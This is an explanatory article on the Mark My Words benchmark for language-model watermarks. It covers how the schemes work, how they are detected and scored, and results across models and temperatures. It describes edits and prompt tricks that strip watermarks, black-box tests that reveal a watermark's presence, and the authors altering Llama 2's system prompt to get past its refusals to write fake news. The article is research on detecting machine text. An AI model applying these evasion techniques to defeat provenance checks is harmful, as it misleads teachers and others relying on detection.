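# Mark My Words: a benchmark for watermarks in language model text

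## How can a language model's text carry a hidden mark?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that the operator of a language model hides in the model's output without readers noticing. The pattern lies entirely in which words the model used where several would have worked equally well, not in a label or invisible characters. Someone with the right secret key can test a passage for the pattern and work out, with a known risk of error, whether the passage came from that model.

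*Mark My Words* (2023) is a benchmark that lets researchers compare text watermarks using a fixed set of writing tasks, edits and measurements. Julien Piet, Chawin Sitawarin, Vivian Fang, Norman Mu and David Wagner wrote it at the University of California, Berkeley, amid growing worry about machine-written propaganda, phishing and student essays. Researchers had reached opposite conclusions about whether text watermarks could work in practice. In the first version of the paper, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) called these results "almost contradictory" and pointed out that the field had no agreed way to evaluate a watermark. So they put the published schemes through the same tests and scored each on text quality, the length of text needed for detection, and how well the watermark survived editing.

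The authors posted the paper to arXiv in December 2023 and revised it in October 2024. A version called *MarkMyWords* appeared at a workshop on the statistics of language models at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine learning conference. The final paper, *MARKMyWORDS*, is on pages 68 to 91 of an IEEE proceedings. Sitawarin lists the venue as SaTML 2025, the Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, which was held in Copenhagen from 9 to 11 April 2025, according to IEEE (2025). In 2023 the authors judged watermarks "good enough to be deployed", but in the published abstract they called them only "nearly practical enough for real-world use".

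A company can also make its model's text recognisable without a watermark, by training a classifier to tell it from human prose or by keeping a copy of everything the model writes and letting people search the archive. Piet and colleagues thought in 2023 that classifiers had become unreliable and would only get worse as models improved. That may have been too pessimistic. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* (August 2026), Scott Aaronson tells academic colleagues who suspect cheating to start with Pangram, a classifier. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, designed one of the four watermarks in the benchmark, so he has no obvious reason to favour classifiers.

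### What a model leaves to chance

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(ℓ(t)/T) / Σ exp(ℓ(s)/T)

Here ℓ(t) is the logit of token t, the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature. The model's choices are more varied when T is high and nearly fixed when it is close to zero. Software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities.

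Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…". "Sugary" is very unlikely to come next. "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely, and it hardly matters which one the reader gets. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.7 and "grey" 0.3. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes about 0.84 to 0.16, and at 0.1 the model picks "overcast" more than 99.9% of the time. Entropy measures how uncertain the choice is. An even choice between two tokens has one bit of entropy, the 0.7 to 0.3 split has 0.88 bits, and a token that is certain to come next has none.

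To watermark text, the operator replaces the ordinary random number in the model's random draw with one computed from a secret key. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at an arbitrary point, instead of rolling dice. The game plays the same, but anyone who knows pi and has a record of the moves can later work out where they came from.

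### Keyed numbers

Piet and colleagues found that all four schemes fit one design, which consists of a source of pseudorandom numbers, a rule that uses each number to pick a token, and a score that the detector computes later. The software that marks the text has the key, the tokens so far and the model's probabilities for the next one, but the detector has only the key and the text. Aaronson regards detection without the prompt or the probabilities as the main technical problem that his scheme solved, since someone checking a suspicious essay has neither.

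The software usually computes the numbers from the text itself, using a keyed hash, a function that turns any input into a random-looking number. The same input and key always give the same number, which is unpredictable without the key. With a window of four tokens, the software hashes tokens 16 to 19 to get the number for token 20. A detector with the key can hash the same four tokens to recover that number.

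A wider window makes the mark more vulnerable to editing. If an editor changes one word, the detector gets wrong numbers for the next four positions as well. According to lecture slides from UC San Diego, such marks tolerate on the order of n/m edits for a text of n tokens and a window of m, which favors short windows. But short windows recur, and each recurrence produces the same number, so an outsider who collects enough text can look for the pattern. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a compromise called min hash, which hashes each token in the window separately and keeps only the smallest result, so that many single edits leave the number unchanged.

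Kuditipudi and colleagues expanded the key into one sequence of numbers that is used for every output. Replacing a word then leaves the mark on neighbouring words intact, but deleting one shifts everything after it, so the detector has to search for the alignment between text and sequence. Their "edit score" allows for inserted and deleted words. It makes the mark harder to remove but raises the risk of false alarms, and it is slow enough that Piet and colleagues ran it on only part of their benchmark.

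Each scheme was published with its own source of numbers, but the parts are interchangeable, and the benchmark covers all the practical combinations. It includes only schemes that were published by August 2023, work on an existing model without retraining, and use the same secret key for marking and checking. Fairoze and colleagues published a scheme with a public checking key that October, too late to be included.

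### Distribution shift and the exponential scheme

The distribution-shift scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues is the easiest to picture. At each step the pseudorandom number shuffles the vocabulary, and a fixed fraction γ of it becomes the "green list". The other tokens are red. The software adds a bias δ to the logit of every green token and then draws as usual. If the green tokens together had probability G before the bias, then afterwards a green token t has the probability

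p′(t) = e^δ · p(t) / (e^δ · G + 1 − G)

and a red one has the same expression without the e^δ on top.

Suppose the model gives "overcast", a red word, a probability of 0.7 and "grey", a green word, a probability of 0.3. A bias of 2 multiplies the odds of green by e², or about 7.4. The odds of "grey" rise from 0.43 to 3.17, so the model now picks it about 76% of the time. After a different run of words, the shuffle may make "overcast" green instead, so readers won't notice a consistent preference for "grey". When "sugary" is green, its odds are also multiplied by 7.4, but its probability rises only to about seven in a million. A much larger bias would start to force bad words into the text.

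The exponential scheme leaves the model's probabilities alone. For each candidate token t the keyed hash supplies a number u(t) between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of

u(t)^(1/p(t))

Suppose "overcast" has probability 0.7 and draws 0.6, while "grey" has probability 0.3 and draws 0.5. Each draw u(t) is raised to the power 1/p(t), and the token with the highest result wins. Here 0.6 to the power 1/0.7 is 0.48 and 0.5 to the power 1/0.3 is 0.10, so "overcast" wins. With draws of 0.2 and 0.9, the results are 0.10 and 0.70, and "grey" wins. After taking logarithms, −ln u(t)/p(t) behaves like a random waiting time for an event that happens at rate p(t), and the winning token is the one with the shortest wait. Among several such events, each comes first with a probability proportional to its rate. Over many draws "overcast" therefore wins 70% of the time, just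 as it would without a watermark. But the winning tokens tend to have high values of u, and a person with the key can look those values up.

Aaronson worked this out at OpenAI in autumn 2022, and Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested it there. Aaronson never published a paper on it, but the idea spread. Google DeepMind built something very similar into SynthID, the watermark in its Gemini text models, and in August 2026 Anthropic announced a version of SynthID for Claude.

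### Inverse transform and binary

Kuditipudi and colleagues' inverse transform scheme arranges the tokens in a secret order along the interval from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability. The software then picks the token whose stretch contains the pseudorandom number. If "grey" comes first and has a probability of 0.3, its stretch runs from 0 to 0.3, and a draw of 0.25 selects it. Tokens earlier in the order therefore go with lower numbers, and the detector looks for this correlation.

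Christ, Gunn and Zamir's binary scheme represents each token as a string of bits and uses the model's probabilities to calculate the chance that the next bit is a 1. If the chance is 0.7, the bit becomes 1 whenever the pseudorandom number is below 0.7. Once there are enough bits for a token, the software converts them back into one. In marked text, 1s occur with low pseudorandom numbers and 0s with high numbers.

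### Indistinguishability

Some researchers want a watermark to be indistinguishable, meaning that nobody without the key can tell marked output from unmarked output, whatever analysis they run. This is a stricter requirement than readers not noticing the mark. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why designers value schemes that preserve the model's distribution. Preserving the distribution is a practical proxy for preserving the model's abilities, and it implies that users cannot detect the mark.

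Distribution shift cannot make marked text indistinguishable from unmarked text, because it changes the model's probabilities. The exponential, inverse transform and binary rules can, because each returns every token with exactly the model's own probability as long as the numbers fed into it are truly random. Pseudorandom numbers only approximate that, and hashing a short window can make the watermark obvious. If the exponential scheme is given the same prompt twice, the same windows produce the same numbers, so the model repeats its answer word for word when it ought to vary. Distribution shift avoids this because it still draws each token at random, even though its green lists repeat too. Christ, Gunn and Zamir's original construction avoids it by first generating some truly random text and using that as the seed for the rest. Aaronson credits them with achieving true cryptographic indistinguishability.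 The benchmark uses a plain sliding window instead, so its results for "binary" apply to the sampling rule and not the full construction. Piet and colleagues think that a practical watermark can do without indistinguishability.

### Testing a passage

Detection is a significance test whose null hypothesis is that the text has no watermark. The detector computes a score and then its p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. If the p-value is below a chosen threshold, the detector flags the text as watermarked.

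For distribution shift, the score can be a simple count of green tokens. If the green list covers half the vocabulary, a 60-token text by a writer who does not know the key has an expected count of 30. By the binomial distribution, the probability of 38 or more green tokens is 2.6%, and of 39 or more it is 1.4%. To keep false alarms under 2%, the rate the benchmark uses, the threshold must be at least 39 green tokens.

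Longer marked passages are more likely to pass the test. In a passage made up entirely of choices like "overcast" or "grey", with a bias of 2, both words are green a quarter of the time and both are red another quarter, so the bias has no effect in those cases. In the rest, the green word is chosen 76% of the time if it was the less likely of the two and 95% if it was the more likely. On average, 68% of the tokens are green, or about 41 in 60, which is just above the threshold, and roughly seven such passages in ten would pass. At 120 tokens, the threshold is 72 and the expected count is 81, so about 97 passages in 100 pass. Because length has such a large effect, the benchmark uses the number of tokens needed as one of its main measures.

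The UC San Diego slides define the test's false positive rate as the chance of an error on any fixed input when only the key is random, so the rate does not depend on the kind of prose being tested. A classifier's error rate is an average over sample texts, and it may be much worse for a writer whose prose resembles none of them. The watermark guarantee assumes that each token is an independent random draw. When a text repeats a phrase, it also repeats the phrase's windows and green lists, so the copies add no evidence and a detector should count them only once.

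### Why the mark needs entropy

For the exponential scheme the evidence in a single token is the value u of the token that won. In unmarked text, u averages 0.5. In marked text it averages

Σ p(t) / (1 + p(t))

with the sum running over all candidate tokens. The reasoning is short. A token of probability p that wins the race has, on average, a u of 1/(1 + p), because an unlikely token can win only with a very high number while a likely one gets by with a middling one. It wins a fraction p of the time. Multiply the two and add up.

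The sum is 0.67 for two equally likely tokens, 0.64 for "overcast" and "grey" at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.91 for ten equally likely tokens. When one token is certain, the sum is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, the same as for unmarked text. The software still runs the selection at such a step, but that token wins whatever its number is.

Much text contains long stretches that leave little choice of next word. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton in which the word after "Principia" has to be "Mathematica". Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, single out computer code as a hard case for the same reason, and Anthropic acknowledges that code generally carries less of a mark than other text. Aaronson, however, thinks most code should have plenty of entropy, because variable names and spacing can be chosen freely and each small problem has many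 equivalent solutions. These views are partly compatible, since a long program may contain enough free choices for detection even though each line contains few. The practical question is then how long the program has to be.

Temperature affects the same sum. At a temperature of 0.1, where "overcast" is all but certain, the expected u drops to 0.50 and the exponential scheme leaves no detectable mark. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* therefore describes the scheme as a method for models that run at nonzero temperature. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, six of the older Claude models may also not carry the watermark reliably if a customer changes the temperature or other sampling settings from their defaults.

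Low temperature weakens distribution shift less, provided that the software adds the bias before it divides by the temperature. Near temperature zero, the model picks the token with the highest logit. The logit for "grey" is 0.85 below the logit for "overcast", so a bias of 2 makes "grey" the higher of the two whenever it is green and "overcast" is red. The text then carries a mark even with no randomness left, but the model's second choice has replaced its first.

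## How does the benchmark score a watermark?

*Mark My Words* compares watermarks on three writing tasks: 100 book reports, 96 short stories and 100 fake news articles, each up to 1,024 tokens long. Piet and colleagues wanted texts that were long enough to carry a watermark and that someone might have reason to check. The book reports represent homework, the stories represent creative work of doubtful authorship, and the articles represent the output of fake news bots. The prompts are short templates, such as a request for a news article about one public figure's visit to another in a given place. The final version adds eight validation tasks, including code, French, translation and multiple choice, to test the watermarks on other kinds of output.

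In 2023 the authors used Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to write all the texts. They chose it partly because its output has low entropy, as they had also noticed in other recent models, and low entropy makes text harder to watermark. Llama 2 often refused to write the requested texts, especially fake news, so they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request.

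They then edit the marked texts in ways that a casual user could manage:

- Software goes through the text and, with a set probability, deletes each word, duplicates it or swaps it with another in the sentence. It also swaps whole sentences.
- GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, suggests synonyms for some of the words.
- A small translation model turns the text into French or Russian and back.
- Simple scripts contract or expand verbs ("do not" becomes "don't"), put everything in lower case, misspell words or add random typos.

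Mark My Words edits only a third of the outputs, about a hundred texts, to save time. With so few texts, a measured detection rate of 40% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

### Quality

Quality is the average grade that a second language model gives the marked texts, compared with its average grade for unmarked ones. If unmarked texts average 80 and marked ones 79.2, the watermark lowers quality by 1%. The final version uses Llama 3 8B as the grader. The 2023 version used Llama 2, which graded each response out of 100 for relevance and fluency, given the task. Mark My Words calls human graders the gold standard, but the 2023 tests covered more than 1,200 combinations of scheme and settings with 300 outputs each. That produced over 360,000 texts before any editing, too many to grade by hand.

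Many researchers use perplexity instead, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model. Low perplexity is supposed to indicate high quality, but repetitive text also has low perplexity because it is predictable. One of the benchmark's outputs turned partway into a string of the letter "l". It scored very well on perplexity, but Llama 2 gave it a poor grade. Piet and colleagues also compared both measures with grades from GPT-3.5. Llama 2's average grades matched them with an R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.84 for perplexity. As a further check, the final version uses MAUVE, a statistic that measures how far apart two collections of texts are.

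The correlation figures are limited evidence that the grades are reliable. They were measured for Llama 2, but Llama 3 now does the grading. They compare averages, which can agree even when the grades of individual texts do not. They also come from unedited texts, although the tamper-resistance score relies on grades for edited ones. GPT-3.5, the grader used for comparison, is also just a language model.

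Other researchers have compared model judges with people. For *WaterBench*, a rival benchmark, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked three people to choose between pairs of answers. GPT-4's choices agreed with theirs at a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 to 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The three people agreed with one another at only 0.59 to 0.62, so GPT-4 did at least as well as another person would have. *Rent-a-RAG* (2026) found a weaker match, with correlations between human and model ratings of 0.46 on answer quality and 0.24 on whether two sentences shared the same information. Results also depend heavily on what the judge has to look for. In *Look It Up* (2026), a model that had to pick the more authentic-looking review or social media post slightly preferred the watermarked ones, sometimes for their chattier tone.

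In *WaterMax*, Giboulot and Furon (2024) used the same three writing tasks but came to the opposite view of perplexity. Of the measures they tried, including model grades and MAUVE, only perplexity and ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text, changed consistently as a watermark became stronger. This does not show that perplexity measures what readers care about, because distribution shift works by choosing less likely tokens, so a larger bias tends to raise perplexity whether or not anyone notices a difference. But if a model's grades barely change with a stronger mark, they may be too coarse to enforce a limit of 1%.

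Researchers have not settled on how to measure text quality. *OpenStamp* (2026) still relies on perplexity alone. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) adds the share of coding and maths problems that the watermarked model gets right, a measure that needs no judge, and reaches much the same conclusions as with perplexity. Neither approach would detect that a model gives every user the same good answer. Piet and colleagues list variety as desirable but do not score it. The protocol in *AutoMark* (2026) includes 100 replies to each of ten prompts to measure variety.

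### Size

Watermark size is the number of tokens the detector needs to detect the watermark. For each output, Mark My Words runs the detector on longer and longer opening stretches of the text until one passes the test at a 2% false positive rate. The size is the median of these lengths, counting a text that never passes as infinitely long. For example, if four texts first pass at 40, 60, 90 and 200 tokens and a fifth never passes, the size is 90.

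A plain detection rate would be simpler than size, but it depends heavily on the length of the texts. *MARKLLM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested watermarks on 200-token texts at a 1% false positive rate, and five of the eight schemes with a result scored 100%. On WaterBench's short factual questions, at the weaker of two settings, three of the four watermarks scored zero. Neither result shows which of the tied schemes is better. Size does, although it doesn't show how much text is needed for the half of texts that need more than the median.

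Two per cent is a lenient false positive rate. The detector would wrongly flag about 20,000 of every million human-written texts. If there were also 10,000 marked texts and the detector caught every one, two out of three flagged texts would still be human-written. Other researchers are stricter. *AutoMark* uses 1%, *OpenStamp* reports results at 0.1% as well, and Giboulot and Furon allow one false alarm in a million.

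The true false positive rate may also differ from the nominal one. Large-scale experiments in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) showed that earlier detection thresholds produced far more false positives than intended when the target rate was low. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) distinguishes a false positive rate that holds on average over all keys from one that holds for every key. If half the keys flagged 1% of human texts and the other half flagged 3%, the average would be 2%. But an operator normally uses one key for a long time, and an operator with one of the worse keys would wrongly flag 3% of human texts for as long as it was in use.

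Testing successive prefixes creates a further problem, because each test gives unmarked text another chance to pass. Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, warn that repeated checks of a growing text can inflate the false positive rate. In an idealised case of distribution shift with half the vocabulary green, unmarked text passes if its first six tokens are all green, which has a probability of 1 in 64, or 1.6%. Failing that, it passes with eight green tokens in the first nine, or ten in the first twelve, and so on. By the 28th token, the chance that it has passed at least once is 5.7%, nearly three times the nominal rate.

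Marked text gets the same extra chances to pass. If each token has a 68% chance of being green, as in the "overcast" and "grey" example, half the texts have passed by 28 tokens, whereas a single test at a fixed length needs about 36 tokens to catch half of them. The benchmark's sizes are therefore somewhat too low, though this should affect the comparison between schemes less, since they are all measured the same way.

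Su and colleagues propose a detector without this flaw. It keeps a running product that starts at 1, and each token multiplies it by a factor that averages no more than 1 in unmarked text. The chance that the product ever reaches 50 in unmarked text is then at most 1 in 50, or 2%, however often anyone checks. In the example, the factor could be 1.36 for a green token and 0.64 for a red one. Marked text would then take about 60 tokens on average to reach 50. The detector in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) gives the same kind of guarantee without storing the full history of the evidence.

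### Tamper resistance

For each edit, Mark My Words measures how much of the text's quality remains and what share of the edited texts the detector still flags. It uses this share instead of size because many edits remove the watermark from more than half the texts, which would make the size infinite.

Mark My Words plots retained quality on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical one. An attacker wants to be at the lower right, where the text is good and the mark is not detected. An attacker can always reach (1, 1) by leaving the text alone and (0, 0) by replacing it with rubbish. They can also reach any point on the line between two edits' points by using one edit on some texts and the other on the rest. The most effective edits therefore form a curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and tamper resistance, R, is twice the area under it. If no edit does better than the diagonal,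 the area is 0.5 and R is 1.

Suppose the only effective edit keeps 90% of quality and leaves 40% of texts detected. The curve rises from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.4), with a triangle of area 0.9 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.18 beneath it. It then climbs to (1, 1), over a strip 0.1 wide and on average 0.7 high, which adds 0.07. The total is 0.25, so R is 0.5. With a single effective edit that keeps a share q of quality and leaves a share w of texts detected, the sum reduces to

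R = 1 − (q − w)

An edit that keeps only 60% of quality and leaves 10% of texts detected also gives an R of 0.5, but it would be much less useful to a student who has to hand in the result. Piet and colleagues considered a score that is easier to interpret, the detection rate under the strongest edit that keeps at least 80% of quality. They rejected it because the cut-off was arbitrary and the results were noisy, with a standard deviation usually about ten times that of R.

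The main comparison in Mark My Words requires an R of at least 0.2, which is a low threshold. By the formula, a watermark can meet it even if one edit removes the mark from 80% of outputs without reducing the quality of the text.

R also leaves out paraphrasing. *Mark My Words* tests it separately, with GPT-3.5 and with Dipper, a model trained to paraphrase, because such models can be hard to obtain and expensive to run, and may watermark their own output. Translation counts towards R because its models are smaller and cheaper. This is reasonable for a benchmark that runs on one graphics card in an hour or less, but a cheat with access to a chatbot doesn't have that limit. *AutoMark* includes paraphrasing by GPT-5.4-mini among its standard attacks. Counting another edit either lowers R or leaves it unchanged. If a paraphraser kept 95% of quality and left 20% of texts detected, R in the worked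 example would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

The benchmark does not count attacks made through the prompt either. A user can ask a capable model to put an emoji after every word and then delete the emojis, which defeats any scheme that hashes the preceding tokens. Mark My Words also assumes that the attacker cannot keep querying the detector while adjusting the text.

### The aggregate score

Each scheme has settings that trade one measure against another, such as the bias in distribution shift. To get a single number, Mark My Words sets a maximum loss of quality and a minimum R, then picks the settings with the smallest size among those that meet both limits. It reruns those settings with new keys and reports the resulting size. In 2023 the limits for the main comparison were a 1% loss of quality and an R of 0.2.

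Suppose one setting needs 50 tokens but loses 3% of quality, another needs 70 tokens and has an R of 0.25, and a third needs 100 tokens and has an R of 0.6. If only the last two stay within the quality limit, the score is 70. A company that expects people to edit its text might well prefer the third setting, but R doesn't affect the score once it is above the minimum.

The second run is there because the best score among many settings is usually partly luck. New keys remove the luck that came from the key, but not from the prompts. *AutoMark*'s private evaluation changes the keys, prompts and sampling seeds together.

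### WaterBench and MarkLLM

Tu and colleagues take the opposite approach, adjusting each watermark until the detector catches about 95% of marked texts, or 70% in a second round, and only then comparing quality. Otherwise a weak watermark can beat a strong one on quality just because it is weak. On Llama 2, the worst quality score in the 70% round would have ranked first in the 95% round.

WaterBench has nine tasks, from factual questions and code completion to summaries and open-ended instructions, and its results are much less favorable to watermarks. On the open-ended instructions, GPT-4 preferred unmarked Llama 2 answers to those of an older OpenAI model 54.7% of the time. With Kirchenbauer and colleagues' distribution-shift watermark, that rate fell to 19% at the weaker setting and 0.6% at the stronger one.

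The design probably accounts for much of this. Tu and colleagues flag a text only when its green tokens exceed the expected number by four standard deviations, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. The 95% target is an average over all nine tasks, including questions whose reference answers are only a few words long. With half the vocabulary green, even an all-green text needs at least 16 tokens to reach four standard deviations. Detecting short answers therefore requires a smaller green list and a large bias, which also make the long answers worse. Piet and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing tasks with long outputs. Their limits suit an operator who will not accept worse text, while WaterBench better fits one who must watermark everything a chatbot writes.

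MarkLLM is a toolkit for both running and testing watermarks, with nine schemes and twelve evaluation tools, including two paraphrasers. Pan and colleagues report each measure separately and do not first match the schemes on strength or quality, so some of their results are hard to interpret. The share of coding problems solved at the first attempt fell from 43% without a watermark to 34% with distribution shift and 20% with the exponential scheme. Perplexity rose from 8.2 to 13.6 and 19.6, respectively. But the exponential rule preserves the model's probabilities, so a loss that large more likely comes from a difference in sampling settings than from the watermark.

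## Which watermark did best, and where did all of them fall short?

Distribution shift did best at temperatures from 0 to 0.7, which Piet and colleagues regard as the usual range. They tried more than 1,200 combinations of scheme and settings, and compared the schemes on two open models, Llama 2 7B-chat and Mistral 7B. The table gives the smallest sizes, in tokens, with a quality loss of at most 1% and an R above 0.2. The first number in each cell is for Llama 2 and the second is for Mistral. A dash means that no setting within these limits let the detector catch half the texts.

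| Temperature | Distribution shift | Exponential | Inverse transform | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 / 48 | – / – | – / – | – / – |
| 0.3 | 55 / 43 | – / 456.5 | – / – | – / – |
| 0.7 | 50 / 43 | 178.5 / 108 | 453.5 / 206 | – / 454.5 |
| 1 | 114.5 / 73 | 100 / 68 | 205 / 116 | 372.5 / 174 |

At a temperature of 0.7, distribution shift needs about 40 words of Llama 2's output to be detected, and the exponential scheme needs three and a half times as many. At temperature 1, the exponential scheme does slightly better on both models, but on Llama 2 it still needs exactly 100 tokens, and distribution shift needs 114.5. Piet and colleagues' claim in the final version's summary that existing schemes can mark Llama 2 "in under 100 tokens" is therefore wrong at that temperature. On Mistral, distribution shift needs fewer than 100 tokens at every temperature.

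Differences of a few tokens mean little. Relaxing the quality limit from 1% to 10% raised distribution shift's size on Llama 2 at temperature 0 from 53 to 55 tokens, which must be noise from the rerun with new keys. Dropping the minimum R changed almost nothing. The main exception was the exponential scheme on Llama 2 at temperature 0.3, whose size became 980 tokens.

The binary scheme probably does badly because it spreads each choice over many bits. When the model is choosing between "overcast" and "grey", only the first bit where their codes differ is undecided. The other bits are forced, so they add only noise to the detector's score.

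### Why distribution shift wins at low temperature

Near temperature 0, the exponential, inverse transform and binary schemes have almost no choice of token. Distribution shift can still promote the second most likely token, because it adds its bias to the logits before the software divides them by the temperature.

It needs a large bias to do this. In the 2023 version, the best settings were a bias of 5 at temperatures up to 0.3, 4 at 0.7, and 2.5 at 1. If one token has a probability of 99% at temperature 1 and its only rival has 1%, the likelier token's logit is 4.6 higher. At temperature 0, a bias of 5 therefore makes the model choose the rival whenever the rival is green and the likelier token is red. The model chooses the likelier token regardless of colour only if that token's probability at temperature 1 is above about 99.3%.

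Surprisingly, such a strong bias lowers quality by less than 1%. In prose, the model's second choice of word is often good too, which must explain some of this. But the low-temperature sizes also depend on a grader that may be too coarse to detect the loss in quality.

At temperature 1, the quality limit forces a weaker bias. A bias of 4 at temperature 0.7 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 300, whereas a bias of 2.5 at temperature 1 multiplies them by only 12. An operator who accepts a 10% loss of quality can use a stronger bias, which reduces the size to 73 tokens on Llama 2 and 38 on Mistral. The exponential scheme needs 80.5 and 58 tokens under the same limit, so even at temperature 1, which scheme does best depends on how much quality the operator will give up.

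### Recommended settings

For distribution shift, Piet and colleagues recommend a green list of half the vocabulary and a sliding window of three tokens. In their early experiments, other green-list sizes made quality, size and R all worse. Longer windows made the mark slower to detect and easier to remove, with no further gain in quality. Min hash over three tokens raised R by a third, but it also raised the size by a third. Kuditipudi and colleagues' fixed key sequence needed more text than hashing at every temperature. Their edit score at least doubled the size once the sequence had more than eight numbers.

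The bias, which is how strongly the software favours green tokens, matters most. Below 2, the mark takes too much text to detect. Raising it further reduces the text needed but lowers quality. Mark My Words suggests choosing the bias for the temperature most users will use. An operator could also set it separately for each request, since the detector only counts green tokens and doesn't use the bias.

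The exponential scheme has no equivalent of the bias. Its recommended settings are a window of three tokens and a skip probability of 0.025, so at one step in forty, on average, the software ignores the key and draws an ordinary random token. This adds only a little variety when users repeat a prompt. The first 50 tokens of an answer have a 28% chance of containing no skipped step, so someone who sends the same prompt ten times will probably see the same opening more than once.

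### Code and multiple choice

The watermarks did much worse on code, one of the validation tasks, than on prose. Piet and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B 300 introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises with automatic tests. They chose problems with long answers to leave more room for the watermark, and used the settings that had worked best on Llama 2 at temperature 1.

The pass rate was 17.5% without a watermark, 11% with distribution shift and 11.5% with the exponential scheme. The detector caught 40% of the programs watermarked with distribution shift and 58% of those watermarked with the exponential scheme. If the 300 problems count as independent trials, each drop in the pass rate is a little over two standard errors. The drops are probably real, but the half-point difference between the two schemes is small enough to be chance.

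Distribution shift can do more harm to code than to a story, because one wrong bracket can stop a program from running, while a reader can forgive one odd word. Suppose the model gives the next token a probability of 99.9%, that token is red, and all the alternatives are green. A bias of 2.5 towards green raises the chance of a wrong token from 0.1% to about 1.2%. If there is only one plausible alternative, the two tokens share a colour half the time and the bias has no effect, so the chance of a wrong token averages about 0.35%. Over 100 such tokens in a program, the chance of at least one error still rises from about 10% to 30%.

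The exponential scheme's loss is harder to explain, because its rule preserves the model's probabilities. Chance may account for part of it. Another likely cause is that code repeats short runs of tokens more often than prose does, and each repeat produces the same pseudorandom numbers, so a bad choice can recur throughout a program. The program as a whole then no longer has its original probability, even though each token taken alone does.

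Accuracy also fell on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Suppose the model gives the right letter a probability of 90% and one wrong letter 10%. If the right letter is red and the wrong one green, a bias of 2.5 raises the chance of a wrong answer to 58%. If every answer also begins with the same three tokens, the same letters are green for the whole exam. The watermark has no benefit here, because nobody can detect it in a one-letter answer.

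### Does a watermark need to be indistinguishable?

Piet and colleagues accept that a watermark cannot harm quality if marked text is indistinguishable from unmarked text, but they think this requirement is stricter than necessary. The distribution-shift watermark does not meet it, yet its texts stayed within 1% of the grade for unmarked text, and it needed the fewest tokens for detection at most temperatures.

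The guarantee can also create a loophole. Christ, Gunn and Zamir's full construction leaves the opening of each text unmarked. A user can add those first few tokens to the prompt, generate again, and repeat until they have an unmarked text of any length. The benchmark therefore uses a skip probability instead.

However, Piet and colleagues think indistinguishability matters for code, because small changes to the distribution can break a program, for example by replacing a token that was nearly certain. Their pass rates of 11% and 11.5% only weakly support this, though the detector caught more programs with the exponential scheme for about the same damage to the code.

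A watermark for code needs to preserve the model's probabilities, but its presence doesn't need to be secret. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether that presence could be detected using only ordinary queries to seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Their test for distribution shift prompts the model to complete a sentence with a random fruit from a short list. The sentence ends in a digit repeated enough times to fill the watermark's hashing window, so changing the digit reshuffles the green list, but changing the words before it does not. If the fruit the model picks most often depends on the digit but hardly on the earlier words, the model is probably watermarked. The test takes about 8,000 queries, which would have cost less than $3 at GPT-4o's prices in late 2024.

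To test for the inverse transform and exponential schemes with a fixed key sequence, one can send the same prompt 1,000 times and count the different answers. An unmarked model that writes varied 50-token answers should produce about 1,000 of them. A model whose watermark key has 256 possible starting points can produce at most 256, and produces about 251 on average. The test costs around 28 cents.

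The tests found the right type of watermark in nearly every setting and rarely flagged a model that did not have it. They also worked on SynthID, which Gloaguen and colleagues ran on one of Google's open models. Leaving random tokens unmarked, much as the benchmark's skip probability does, only partly hid the watermark. With a key of 256 numbers, the test still succeeded when 5% of tokens were unmarked, but with 2,048 numbers it succeeded at 2% and failed at 5%.

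These results support the case against requiring watermarked prose to be indistinguishable from unmarked prose. The practical versions of the exponential and inverse transform schemes give up flexibility at low temperature to preserve the distribution, yet an outsider can still discover them for less than a dollar. The results do not show that the full guarantee is impossible, because Gloaguen and colleagues considered Christ, Gunn and Zamir's own construction too slow for practical use and did not test it. They did test a version of the exponential scheme that borrows that construction's main idea and marks a token only when the preceding tokens were unpredictable enough. As they raised the required unpredictability, the mark became harder to detect both with and without the key, but the difficulty grew faster without it.

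Keeping a watermark secret still has some value. A user who learns that a model is watermarked can switch to one that isn't, and someone who wants to forge a watermark or remove one usually has to find out first that it exists. But detecting a watermark takes hundreds or thousands of queries to the model, so an outsider with one essay and no key cannot use these tests to tell whether the essay is watermarked.

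### The change of verdict

In 2023, Mark My Words described watermarks as ready for deployment. The final version describes them as nearly ready, and its summary adds that existing schemes "still struggle at code generation".

The final version's more cautious verdict reflects the wider range of tasks, since the results on prose were no worse than before. On Llama 2, at temperatures up to 0.7, distribution shift needed about 60 to 80 tokens in the 2023 version and 50 to 55 in the final one. Piet and colleagues still describe it as "practical enough to be deployed today" for natural language. But the cautious verdict suits a general chatbot better, because a chatbot has to write code and answer short questions as well as produce essays. Its operator would have to weaken the watermark or turn it off for some requests, and accept that those outputs will be hard to trace.

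### Stricter tests and newer models

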